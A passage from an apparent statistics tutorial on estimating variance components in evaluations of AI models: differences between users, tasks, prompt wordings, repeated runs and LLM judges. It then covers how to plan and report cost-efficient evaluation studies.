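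More runs would barely narrow the interval. Even if the team knew each user's true average exactly, the interval from ten users would still run from 19 to 133, because another ten might be more or less alike. The standard deviation between users is no easier to estimate than the standard deviation between parts in a gauge study, and Minitab found in simulations that a gauge study needs about 35 parts to get within 20% of the true value nine times in ten, and about 135 parts to get within 10%.

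In Kishore's simulated grading study, the wording component is 0.053, based on four versions of the instructions. Its interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996, so the upper limit is almost 19 times the estimate. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for a more stable estimate, which is practical because paraphrases take little work to produce. Recruiting ten users takes far more work and gives an estimate of the user component that is no more precise than the one ten paraphrases give for wording.

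Satterthwaite's method also assumes that user effects are normally distributed. One employee who pastes the wrong file every time can dominate the mean square for users, so the analyst should look at the ten user averages before trusting the interval.

### When an estimate comes out negative

Estimating a variance component by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. For example, if another ten users produce a mean square of 340 while the user-by-task mean square stays at 400, the estimated user component is (340 − 400) / 60 = −1. If users didn't differ at all, more than half of such studies would give a negative estimate.

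Minitab's *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study* gives the usual remedy for a negative estimate, which is to report it as zero. That is reasonable for a single study as long as nobody takes the zero as proof that users are all alike. Treating the mean square of 400 as exact gives a rough upper limit on the user component. With nine degrees of freedom, an observed user mean square of 340 is compatible with a true value as high as 9 × 340 / 2.7 = 1,133, so the user component could be as high as (1,133 − 400) / 60 = 12, which is a standard deviation of 3.5 points between users.

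An analyst who combines several studies should keep the negative estimates, because replacing them with zeros while leaving the overestimates unchanged makes the average too high.

A strongly negative estimate usually points to a fault in the study. For example, a scorer might rank the five replies to each prompt against one another and give them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Every cell then averages 60, whoever wrote the prompt, so the differences the study was meant to find are lost. The user-by-task mean square is zero and the run mean square is 1,000, which makes the interaction estimate −200. Negative estimates are rare when a factor's levels differ a lot. Zhou, Wen and colleagues got a positive estimate for differences between problems with all 16 models.

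Some software tests whether a component is zero by comparing statistical models with and without it. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the usual reference distribution is wrong for this test, because zero is the smallest value a component can have. The standard p-value is twice as large as it should be, so analysts who rely on it will dismiss some real differences.

### Percentages and the factory rules

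In the example, differences among the ten users account for 10% of the variance. Their standard deviation is 6.3 points, which is 32% of the total standard deviation of 20, because √0.10 ≈ 0.32. A report that gives either percentage without saying whether it refers to variance or standard deviation can mislead readers by a factor of three.

| Source | Share of variance | Share of standard deviation |
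|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50% | 71% |
| Users | 10% | 32% |
| User-by-task | 15% | 39% |
| Runs | 25% | 50% |
| Sum | 100% | 191% |

Factory rules for accepting a gauge use standard deviations. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) guidelines. A measuring system is acceptable if its variation is less than 10% of the process's variation, may be acceptable between 10% and 30%, and needs improvement above 30%. As shares of variance, these limits are 1% and 9%. JMP's *Gauge R&R Report* lists a variant by Barrentine (1991), which splits the 10–30% band at 20% into "adequate" and "marginally acceptable".

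In the invented study, users, the interaction and runs together make up half of the variance, or 71% of the standard deviation, which clearly fails the AIAG rule. Users alone make up 10% of the variance, or 32% of the standard deviation, so they would fail too. They would wrongly pass if someone compared the 10% with the limits meant for standard deviation.

Wheeler (2021), in *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study*, criticizes the method behind these rules, and his own criteria are much more lenient. They use the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from the parts, which here is 200/400 = 0.50. According to Minitab, a value between 0.50 and 0.80 makes a gauge "second class", which is usually good enough to detect a large shift in a production process. The same data therefore fail the AIAG standard but just pass Wheeler's. Minitab says the standards differ because the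 AIAG limits come from car manufacturing, where parts must meet tight tolerances, while Wheeler's come from a tradition of watching for changes in a process average.

The main objection to the AIAG percentages is that they don't add up to 100%. The AIAG formulas divide each source's standard deviation by the total standard deviation, but standard deviations don't add, so the shares sum to 191% in the last row of the table. A reader who takes 71% to mean that most of the variation comes from measuring is wrong. *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* makes this criticism and starts from the sum of the variances instead.

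Shares of variance add up, but they still depend on which tasks the team picked. If the team replaced some folders with much easier and much harder ones, the task component might rise from 200 to 1,000. The users' share of the standard deviation would then fall from 32% to 18%, moving it from "needs improvement" to "may be acceptable", even though the users and the model hadn't changed. A factory avoids this by choosing parts that represent its production, but an AI team rarely has such a well-defined range of tasks.

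The rules also assess whether the gauge can distinguish one part from another, which evaluators seldom ask. A company that tests one model needs to know whether a 6-point difference between typical users matters for its business, not whether the scores can distinguish folders. It can judge the importance of that difference from the standard deviation in points. If users' scores follow a bell curve, about one in six users will score more than 6.3 points below the average.

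### When the data are incomplete

Subtracting mean squares works only if the table is complete. If user 4 missed the two hardest folders, that user's average is too high, and the expected mean squares above no longer hold. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) handles such gaps. It finds the components that make the observed scores most probable, after adjusting for estimating the mean from the same scores.

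With complete data, mean squares and REML give the same estimates as long as none is negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which had models from several providers score the same material, used mean squares for this reason. In Kishore's example, the estimates matched to three decimal places, and randomly deleting 3% of the ratings changed no REML component by more than 0.001. But the gaps left by people who give up on a hard folder aren't random, and REML can't fully correct for them.

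In lme4, a package for the statistics language R, the formula for the invented study is

`score ~ 1 + (1 | user) + (1 | task) + (1 | user:task)`

The first 1 is the overall mean. Each term in parentheses asks for one variance component, and the remainder is the run component. For the part of the study without people, the formula is

`score ~ 1 + (1 | task) + (1 | task:wording)`

Fixed terms go outside the parentheses. Adding `position`, for example, adjusts for users who improve as they work through the folders.

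Leaving out `(1 | user:task)`, an easy mistake, adds the interaction variance to the remainder. In the example, the remainder rises from 100 to about 151, so an analyst who labels it "randomness" overstates the run variance by about half. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) uses a formula without interactions and warns readers not to treat its remainder as pure repeat noise.

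Standardizing each user's scores to the same average makes the user component zero by construction. *Same Text, Different Numbers* keeps the raw scores so that consistent differences between providers stay in the data.

### When to use a Bayesian analysis

REML still depends on the ten users in the study. When a factor has few levels, Kishore suggests considering Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. The prior can include what the team knows from earlier studies. The result is a full range of plausible values for each component, none of them negative.

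With ten users, the prior matters a great deal. Suppose the analyst uses a half-normal prior (the right half of a bell curve centered on zero) for the standard deviation between users. The approximate results for the example are:

| Scale of the prior | What it assumes | Estimated standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Almost certainly below 20 points | 6.7 points | 4.0 to 12 |
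| 2 points | Almost certainly below 4 points | 4.6 points | 3.0 to 6.7 |

The narrower interval in the second row comes from the assumption, not from better data. An analyst should choose the prior before seeing the scores, justify it, and show how the result changes with a wider prior.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. They are designed for nested data, such as questions within benchmarks within subject areas, and for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups, so a few lucky runs affect the result less.

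The priors in its examples need checking before a team uses them for differences between people. One example compares a model's accuracy in coding and in reasoning, and gives the standard deviation between the two areas a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. That makes values above 0.2 very unlikely. The model scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. With more than a thousand questions in each area, the data outweighed the prior, but a few dozen scores from each of ten users would be too little data to do so. The user studies described earlier found standard deviations from 0.10 to 1.18, so a scale of about 1 would be safer. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior alone to see whether they look realistic, which would show if the prior rules out ordinary differences between people.

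### Pass-or-fail scores

Many tests record only whether an answer is right. In these tests, the score of a run with probability p of success has a variance of p(1 − p), so the run component depends on how often the model succeeds.

| Chance of success | Run variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 68% | 0.218 |
| 90% | 0.090 |
| 95% | 0.048 |
| 99% | 0.010 |

If a share p̂ of a cell's r runs succeeded, the within-cell variance described earlier is r / (r − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂).

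The total variance of a single score follows the same formula, with the overall average in place of p. A model that averages 68% always has a total variance of 0.218, and the components must add up to that amount. When a new version averages 95%, the total drops to 0.048, and no component can be larger than that. A smaller user component after an upgrade therefore doesn't show that users have become more alike.

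The split of the total variance between tasks and runs varies from test to test. Wang found that models' success rates on individual questions fit a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), with many questions near 0% or 100%. In that distribution, differences between questions and randomness between runs each contribute half of the total. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that runs contributed less, about a quarter for the median model. On average, 80% of their problems had the same result on all five runs. They used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than is common in tests with repeated attempts, and note that including more problems of medium difficulty would also have raised the share for runs.

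An analyst who ignored the components would treat their data, 99 problems with five runs each, as 495 independent results. For the median model, the resulting interval would be about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on the same 99 problems.

### The logistic mixed model

A logistic mixed model applies the components to the log-odds of success instead of the score:

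log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + T + U + TU

Each run then succeeds with probability p. There is no separate run term, because the random draw of success or failure already accounts for variation between runs. In lme4, the command is `glmer` with `family = binomial`, and the right-hand side of the formula stays the same. Estimating TU still requires repeated runs of each cell.

The log-odds scale lets a team compare users at different levels of accuracy. Suppose the standard deviation between users is 0.8 logits, the unit of log-odds. The table shows the success rates of users one standard deviation below and above the middle.

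| Middle user | One standard deviation below | One standard deviation above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| 95% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

Users differ equally in skill in both rows, but the gap in percentage points shrinks to about a fifth of its size. If users and runs were the only sources of variation, the users' share of the variance in single scores would fall from about 12% to 4%. Two studies that report shares of 12% and 4% may therefore have found identical differences in skill.

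The choice of scale also affects the user-by-task interaction (TU). A user who is 0.8 logits better than average gains 19 percentage points on a folder with a 50% success rate but only about 3 on a folder with a 95% rate. An analysis of percentages counts this difference as an interaction, while a logistic model accounts for it without a TU term. A company deciding where training would prevent the most errors should use percentages, because errors are what cost it money. Someone testing whether certain users have a special weakness on certain folders should use log-odds.

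In the NIST report on benchmark statistics, Keller and colleagues recommend considering models of this family, which they call generalized linear mixed models. In their tests, the method gave average scores similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions, and it also estimated each question's difficulty. They reported that chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the tested models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. A team could use such estimates to find a folder with a faulty answer key, because that folder would look implausibly hard for everyone.

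The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The usual model assumes that task difficulties follow a bell curve in log-odds, which is doubtful if most folders succeed every time or fail every time. A folder that fails on every run might have a success rate of 5% or 0.01%, and the choice between them depends entirely on the assumed curve. NIST notes that some of the models' assumptions can be checked. A simple check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and count how many folders succeed on every run or fail on every run. If the real data contain many more such folders than the simulated data, the task and user components in logits are unreliable, and the components calculated from the raw zeros and ones are safer for describing this particular test.

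Short rating scales, such as grades from 1 to 5, fall between the two kinds of score. Stanford AIMS Lab says it is usually defensible to treat the grades as ordinary numbers if there are at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Otherwise, an ordinal model estimates each grader's cutoffs between grades, so that a grader who never gives a 5 doesn't make good prompts look mediocre.

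## Deciding how many users, wordings and runs to pay for

Once a team has estimated the variance components, it can calculate how precise a larger or cheaper study would be before paying for it. This calculation is called a design projection, or a D-study in generalizability theory. The team can use it to decide whether to spend its next $600 on ten more users or 6,000 more runs.

### What each component adds to the error

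Averaging over n independent levels of a factor divides that factor's variance by n. In a fully crossed study with t tasks, u users, w wordings and r runs of each combination, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(T)/t + σ²(U)/u + σ²(W)/w + σ²(TU)/(tu) + σ²(TW)/(tw) + σ²(UW)/(uw) + σ²(TUW)/(tuw) + σ²(R)/(tuwr)

and its square root is the standard error. If the claim covers only the tasks in the study, the tasks are fixed and the first term drops out.

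In the replay example, the mean squares gave components of 40 for users, 60 for user-by-task and 100 for runs. Users wrote their own prompts, so there is no separate wording term. With the same 12 fixed tasks for everyone, the variance of the average is

40/u + 60/(12u) + 100/(12ur)

| Users | Runs per prompt | User term | User-by-task term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.31 points |
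| 10 | 5 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.16 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.12 points |
| 20 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.63 points |

The number of runs appears only in the last term. If the ten users happen to write better prompts than most employees, running their prompts again measures those users' results more precisely, but the average stays too high for the company as a whole, and only adding users can reduce that error.

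The same applies to wordings. The earlier pass-or-fail example had components of 0.002 for wording, 0.020 for task-by-wording and 0.096 for runs. For 50 fixed folders, they give these standard errors:

| Plan | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 50 | 6.6 points |
| One wording, six runs | 300 | 5.2 points |
| Six wordings shared out among the folders, one run | 50 | 5.2 points |
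| Six wordings for every folder, one run each | 300 | 2.7 points |

Giving each folder one of the six wordings at random costs no more than using a single wording and is as precise as running that single wording six times. But the team can't estimate the size of the wording component this way, so it needs a figure from elsewhere to calculate the standard error.

For right-or-wrong scores, the variance components have to be estimated on the 0/1 scale because, as Messing notes, these projection formulas don't work with components in log-odds.

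### What it costs to generalize to new tasks

If the claim extends to future invoices, the variance must include the task term again. The task component is 200, so with 12 tasks it adds 200/12 = 16.7. The standard error rises from 2.16 to 4.62 points for ten users and five runs, and from 1.63 to 4.40 for 20 users and one run. Doubling the number of users now hardly helps, because most of the error comes from having only 12 tasks.

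A team can often add tasks without adding sessions. Each of these layouts uses 240 sessions, with one run of each prompt:

| Layout | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|
| 20 users, all doing the same 12 tasks | 4.40 points |
| 10 users, all doing the same 24 tasks | 3.61 points |
| 20 users, each doing 12 of 24 tasks | 3.32 points |
| 20 users, each doing 12 tasks that nobody else does | 1.87 points |

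The last layout gives the most precise average, but it requires 240 folders with answer keys. It also cannot separate task difficulty from the user-by-task interaction, so it suits a team that has already estimated the components and now needs only the average.

### The best number of replays per user

Users cost far more than runs, so a few extra runs can be worthwhile even though they reduce only a small part of the error. Suppose it costs $60 to have one user do 12 tasks and $1.20 to replay all 12 prompts once. How many replays per user give the most precision for the money?

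Call the variance that more replays can't reduce A, and the variance of a user's average due to runs in a single replay B. With the 12 tasks fixed, A = 40 + 60/12 = 45 and B = 100/12 = 8.33. If c is the cost of a user and s the cost of a replay, then

variance = (A + B/r) / u

cost = u(c + sr)

The best r is the one that makes the product of variance and cost as small as possible. The number of users cancels out of the product, which leaves

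(A + B/r)(c + sr) = Ac + Bs + Asr + Bc/r

Only the last two terms depend on r. One rises with r and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

r = √(Bc / (As)) = √(8.33 × 60 / (45 × 1.20)) ≈ 3.0

The team should replay each prompt about three times. The exact number matters little, as a budget of $3,000 shows:

| Replays per user | Users the budget buys | Standard error |
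|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.04 points |
| 3 | 47 | 1.01 points |
| 5 | 45 | 1.02 points |
| 10 | 41 | 1.06 points |
| 30 | 31 | 1.21 points |

Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The rule gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 8,400 units with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

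Zhou, Wen and colleagues apply the rule to automated benchmarks by comparing the cost of a new, verified programming problem with the cost of one model response. In their data, the best number of runs rises above one when a problem costs more than about 3.5 responses. But because runs come in whole numbers, a second run improves precision for the money only when a problem costs more than about seven responses. Five runs would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a response.

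The rule doesn't apply to live scores, since a user can't do a folder again as if for the first time. The choice for these scores is between more users and more tasks per user. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) recommends recruiting more people for shorter periods if responses vary more between people than within them, and fewer people for longer if the reverse is true. Practical limits can override this. *Power contours* (2019), which plots a study's statistical power against the number of participants and the number of trials per person, suggests more trials per person when few participants are available, as in a company with only six bookkeepers.

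Comparing two similar models can require many more replays. If the team runs the same users' prompts on both, most differences between users cancel, but the two models' run variances add, as Wang found for benchmarks. Suppose the variance of the gap between the models has components of 2 for users, 10 for user-by-task and 200 for runs, and a replay on both models costs $2.40. The rule then gives about 12 replays.

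### Repeats that measure the precision

Even when extra runs barely make the average more precise, a team needs some of them to estimate its precision. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give this as their main reason for running each problem more than once. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. But a team can't estimate the run variance from single runs, and it needs that variance to calculate the interval for the fixed benchmark. Repeats may help more on other benchmarks or at higher temperatures.

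The team doesn't have to repeat every task. Cheng, Du and colleagues consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026). If all five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues run every task once and then run 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs of the same task rarely disagree, a narrower interval is justified.

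The method was tested on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. In 15 of 16 model configurations, it gave narrower 95% intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals are for the score on the fixed set of tasks, so they don't include uncertainty about new tasks.

### Halving the error on MMLU

Messing tested whether design projections lead to better spending. Using his MMLU data, he compared three ways to spend the same budget of model calls:

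- one wording with three runs of each question
- one wording with one run of each question
- a split among questions, wordings and runs chosen by design projection

The projection put new questions first, because questions differed so much in difficulty, and added wordings once all 200 questions were in use. With 600 calls, for example, the first strategy runs every question three times in the same words, while the third can run every question once in each of three wordings. In 1,000 simulated studies at each budget, the guided strategy had roughly half the typical error of standard single-wording evaluation. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the simpler methods.

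Wording accounted for only a small share of the variance, but once all 200 questions were in use, it was the largest remaining source of error that more spending could reduce. The gain from adding wordings therefore depends on the 200-question limit. MMLU has thousands more questions, and a team that could use them would have less reason to add wordings. The figures also come from a version of the paper with five wordings, apparently including the one with cut-off responses that Messing later excluded. Averaging over wordings helps most when one gives very different results from the others, so a team with carefully checked templates may gain less.

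### Why more data can make an interval worse

An interval based on one wording or one judge becomes less trustworthy as the number of tasks grows, because more tasks narrow the interval without correcting the error from using only that wording or judge. Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons on average over all acceptable judges and wordings, but 41.5% with the one judge and wording that the team uses. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% interval extends almost 10 points either way, so the 1.5-point error hardly matters, and the interval contains 40% in about 94% of studies. With 2,000 comparisons, it extends about 2 points either way and contains 40% in about 72% of studies. With 20,000, it contains 40% in less than 1% of studies.

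Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had three language models judge 4,676 of these matches, each with five wordings of the instructions, and then simulated studies of different sizes. With 100 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target about as often as they should, but with 2,000 matches they contained it only 78% of the time.

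Intervals computed from the average over all the judges and wordings, with the variance of both included, kept their coverage at 95% or above. In the larger samples they were wider than necessary because they also allowed for judges and wordings outside the study, whereas the target in the simulation was the average over only those in the study.

Extra runs cause the same problem in a user study. An analyst who treats the 600 replies in the replay example as independent gets a standard error of √(400/600) = 0.82 points. The correct figure for the 12 fixed tasks is 2.16, so the analyst's 95% interval contains the true value about 54% of the time. If the team replays the same prompts 100 times instead of five, the analyst's standard error falls to 0.18 but the correct one falls only to 2.12, and coverage drops to about 13%.

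### Four calls or five

Kishore's tutorial shows how to compare designs with a generalizability coefficient instead of a standard error. Its data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method and say nothing about how much real models differ. For the short texts graded by language models, the projections are:

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
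| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 |

Five runs with one wording and one model raise the coefficient from .74 to .78. Two wordings with each of two models reach .88 with only four calls. The relative error variance of the four-call design is

0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148

Using two wordings halves the text-by-wording component, and using two models halves the text-by-model component. Together they make four combinations, which divides the last two components by four. Five runs with one wording and one model reduce only the run component (0.108), and even with unlimited runs of that kind the coefficient would be only .80.

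For a pass mark, the same design has a dependability coefficient of .84, but this figure is much less certain because it depends on how much models differ in strictness. If that component were 4.1, the upper limit of its interval, the coefficient would be only about .33.

### Running a pilot

A pilot should use the same model as the main study. In Messing's simulations, using components from a noisy model to plan a study of a more consistent one gave projections that were wrong by 127–154%. The pilot can be small:

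1. Write down the claim and the largest standard error that would still support it, such as 1.5 points.
2. Run an automated pilot with 30 folders, three checked wordings and five runs, for 450 calls. Messing's minimum is two wordings and three runs, or 180 calls, which cost him less than $1.
3. Recruit about ten people similar to the intended users, give them all the same 12 folders, and replay each opening prompt three times. At the prices above, this costs $636.
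4. Calculate the components and their intervals.
5. Put the components into the formula for several possible designs, and choose the cheapest one that meets the target.
6. Repeat step 5 with a higher value for the user component.

Messing checked how well a small pilot predicts the precision of a larger study in which three language models judged the political leaning of other models' answers. He used a $16 subset of 4,050 calls to project the variance of the full study, which had 54,000 calls and cost $75. When the judges chose between two answers, the projection was within 5.8% of the actual variance. When they gave ratings from 1 to 5, it was 25.5% too low, which makes the standard error about 14% too small. For both formats, the pilot correctly identified the largest components of variance. Because the pilot data were part of the full data, a separate pilot would probably predict somewhat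 less well.

### Planning with an uncertain user component

The user component is usually the least certain number in the plan. In the replay example, the estimate is 40, with a 95% interval from 17 to 175. Using it unadjusted is risky, because an estimate from so few users is too low more than half the time.

*Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a remedy by Browne, who recommends planning with the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance. For the user component, which has ν = 6.6 effective degrees of freedom, this is approximately

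ν × component / χ²(0.20, ν) = 6.6 × 40 / 3.5 ≈ 75

where χ²(0.20, ν) is the point with 20% of the chi-squared distribution below it. For a standard error of 1.5 points with 12 fixed tasks and three replays, the team needs 22 users if the component is 40 and 37 if it is 75. The table shows the standard errors that each plan would produce.

| True user component | With 22 users | With 37 users |
|---|---|---|
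| 17 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 40 | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 75 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 175 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |

The 15 extra users cost about $950, and the team may not need them. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found in simulations that Browne's rule makes 80% of studies larger than necessary, by up to 50% when the pilot is small.

The number of replays is much less sensitive to this uncertainty. The cost rule gives 4.4 replays if the user component is 17 and 1.5 if it is 175, so three remains a reasonable choice.

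By recruiting in stages, the team can avoid paying for all 37 users at the start. It first tests 22, including the ten from the pilot if the model, folders and scoring haven't changed, and then estimates the component again. If the estimate is still 40, its interval runs from about 22 to 97. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes this approach, called an internal pilot, for trials in which groups such as clinics each contribute several results, as each user does here. It warns that nobody knows how early in a trial the new estimate is stable enough to rely on. The decision to recruit more users should depend only on how much the scores vary, because a team that keeps recruiting until its preferred model is ahead will find a winner too often.

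## Checking and reporting the result

Variance shares always add up to 100%, even when a biased scorer, one unusual user or a narrow choice of tasks has distorted them. The team should check for these problems before it publishes the variance components or uses them to plan a larger study.

### The scorer as a hidden source

Suppose one person graded all 600 replies in the replay example. If that person is stricter than most graders, the components don't show it, just as they don't show a wrong answer key. But a grader who favors long replies gives higher scores to employees whose prompts produce them, which looks like user skill. A grader who scores the same reply differently on different days adds to the run component. If the result changes when someone else grades the same saved replies, that is a sign of a grading problem.

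Messing measured scorer variation in AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to requests about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Three language models judged 141 responses, with five wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Together with the wording-by-judge interaction described earlier, these differences made up nearly three quarters of the variance. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

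A version of the paper dated April 2026 contains a nearly identical figure, 43.9%, with a different meaning. It is the share for judges' disagreements about particular responses, from an analysis that treated the judges as fixed and so excluded their overall strictness from the total. Anyone who quotes "44% for judges" should say which figure they mean.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri gave seven language models the question-and-answer parts of 1,946 company earnings calls. All seven scored the same texts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and management clarity, using the same definitions and scales. On average, the variance divided almost equally:

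- 34.4% came from differences between texts that the models agreed on.
- 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others on every text.
- 32.2% was left over. It combines disagreements about particular texts with any run-to-run randomness, because each model scored each text once.

Only the first part can reflect real differences between the texts, and it may also include mistakes that all the models share. It ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for the proportion of specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money. The models agreed poorly on that last measure even though it came with an explicit counting rule, partly because their word counts for a text ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than double it. Using the true word count instead raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. An invoice team should likewise leave counting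 and adding to an ordinary program.

### Adding scorers to the study

The team can measure scorer variation without grading everything again. For example, it could take two of the five replies to each of the 120 prompts and have three scorers grade all 240 replies twice, in random order and without seeing the earlier grades. Each grade is then a sum of these terms:

grade = mean + task + user + task×user + reply + scorer + scorer×task + scorer×user + scorer×reply + regrade

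The reply term is the model's own run-to-run variation, without the scorer's inconsistency. The scorer term is strictness, and scorer×user would reveal a preference for the kind of replies that some users get. In lme4, the formula is

`grade ~ 1 + (1 | task) + (1 | user) + (1 | task:user) + (1 | reply) + (1 | scorer) + (1 | scorer:task) + (1 | scorer:user) + (1 | scorer:reply)`

where every reply has its own label and the remainder is the regrade component.

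The second round of grading matters because automated scorers can be inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open-weight models each judged the same material three times with identical settings. On two of the benchmarks, a judge's agreement with itself ranged from 0.27 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

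Repeats also let an analyst separate sources of variance that *Same Text, Different Numbers* had to leave combined. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese-language practice essays three times each. Differences in strictness between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance, disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeats for 7.8%.

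Differences in scorer strictness can greatly reduce the precision of an average. In the replay example, the average for the 12 fixed tasks had a variance of 4.67 and a standard error of 2.16 points. Suppose the scorer component of variance is 25, meaning that scorers typically differ from the average scorer by 5 points. With one scorer, the variance is 4.67 + 25 = 29.67 and the standard error is 5.4 points. Averaging over three scorers reduces the standard error to about 3.6 points. Comparing two models graded by the same scorer avoids most of this error, because a strict scorer lowers both models' scores.

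### One unusual level can dominate

Most of a variance component may come from one level of its factor. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin analyzed 12,933 answers to questions in eight languages from a study of 20 brands. Software scored the sentiment of each answer from −1 to 1. Query language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in these scores with English included and 5.1% without it. Leaving out any one of the other languages gave between 26.8% and 28.0%.

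English answers made up an eighth of the total but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. They may really have been more negative, or the scoring software may have treated English differently. The software had learned to recognize sentiment from tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in the documented training set for that task. The data can't separate the two explanations, so the revised paper no longer presents the split as a finding about the answers alone. Żatuchin also withdrew the earlier version's calculations of how to divide a budget among repeats, prompts, providers and languages.

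The shares of variance for language with and without English, 26.5% and 5.1%, have different denominators, because the total variance fell by 65% when the English answers were removed. The difference of 21.4 percentage points therefore can't be attributed to English. The share for brands rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, although the variance between brands fell by almost half. The standard deviations are easier to interpret. The standard deviation between languages was about 0.105 with English and 0.027 without it.

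A user who keeps attaching the wrong file can have the same effect. If this mistake had lowered the average of the weakest of the ten employees in the replay example from 57 points to 20, and nothing else had changed, the user component would have been 267 instead of 40.

To check for this, the analyst recalculates the component, leaving out each user in turn. In the original data, the results range from 29 to 46, so no single employee is responsible for the estimate. In the data with the wrong files, leaving out the employee who attached them would reduce the component from 267 to 29. The team should then look at the saved prompts. A technical fault in the study is a reason to exclude the data, but if employees often attach the wrong file in normal work, the result belongs in the study. Either way, the report should give both figures.

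### Comparing shares across studies

Reliability coefficients depend on the choice of material, just as variance shares do. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against checklists of ten facts and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for those verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones, so it was almost no use for detecting the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

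Zhu recommends recalculating any such coefficient from correct verdicts if a team has them. If the two figures are about the same, the coefficient mostly reflects the material.

The choice of people has a similar effect. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) points out that a test can look less reliable with university students than with other people of the same age. Students are more alike, so even if measurement error is the same, it is larger relative to the differences between them.

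A small user component in a uniform sample therefore says little about the public. Suppose the ten employees in the replay example are all bookkeepers, with a user component of 40. The company now plans to sell the product to the public. Half of the customers will resemble the bookkeepers, and the other half will vary just as much but score 20 points lower on average. Each half then averages 10 points from the overall mean, so the user component becomes

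40 + 10² = 140

If the other components stay the same, the users' share of the variance rises from 10% to 28%. The company could not have predicted this increase from the bookkeepers' scores.

A report therefore needs to describe the users and tasks, and give variances or standard deviations next to the percentages. Even the variances are comparable only if the studies used similar people, tasks and scoring scales. Sunkavalli, for example, selected essays to cover the range of human grades, and notes that the judges' share would probably have been smaller without this selection.

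### When a few users have erratic results

The usual statistical model assumes that runs vary equally for everyone. In the replay example, the run component is 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10 points between replies to the same prompt. But suppose eight users have a run variance of 50 and two users, whose vague prompts the model interprets differently each time, have a run variance of 300. The average is

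(8 × 50 + 2 × 300) / 10 = 100

The standard deviation is about 7 points for the eight steady users and 17 for the other two, so the published figure of 10 is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

The interval calculated earlier for the run component, 88 to 114, is also misleading because it assumes equal variances. If a fifth of all employees write such vague prompts, about one in nine samples of ten employees includes none of them, and the run component is then about 50. Roughly as many samples include four or more, which raises the run component to 150 or higher.

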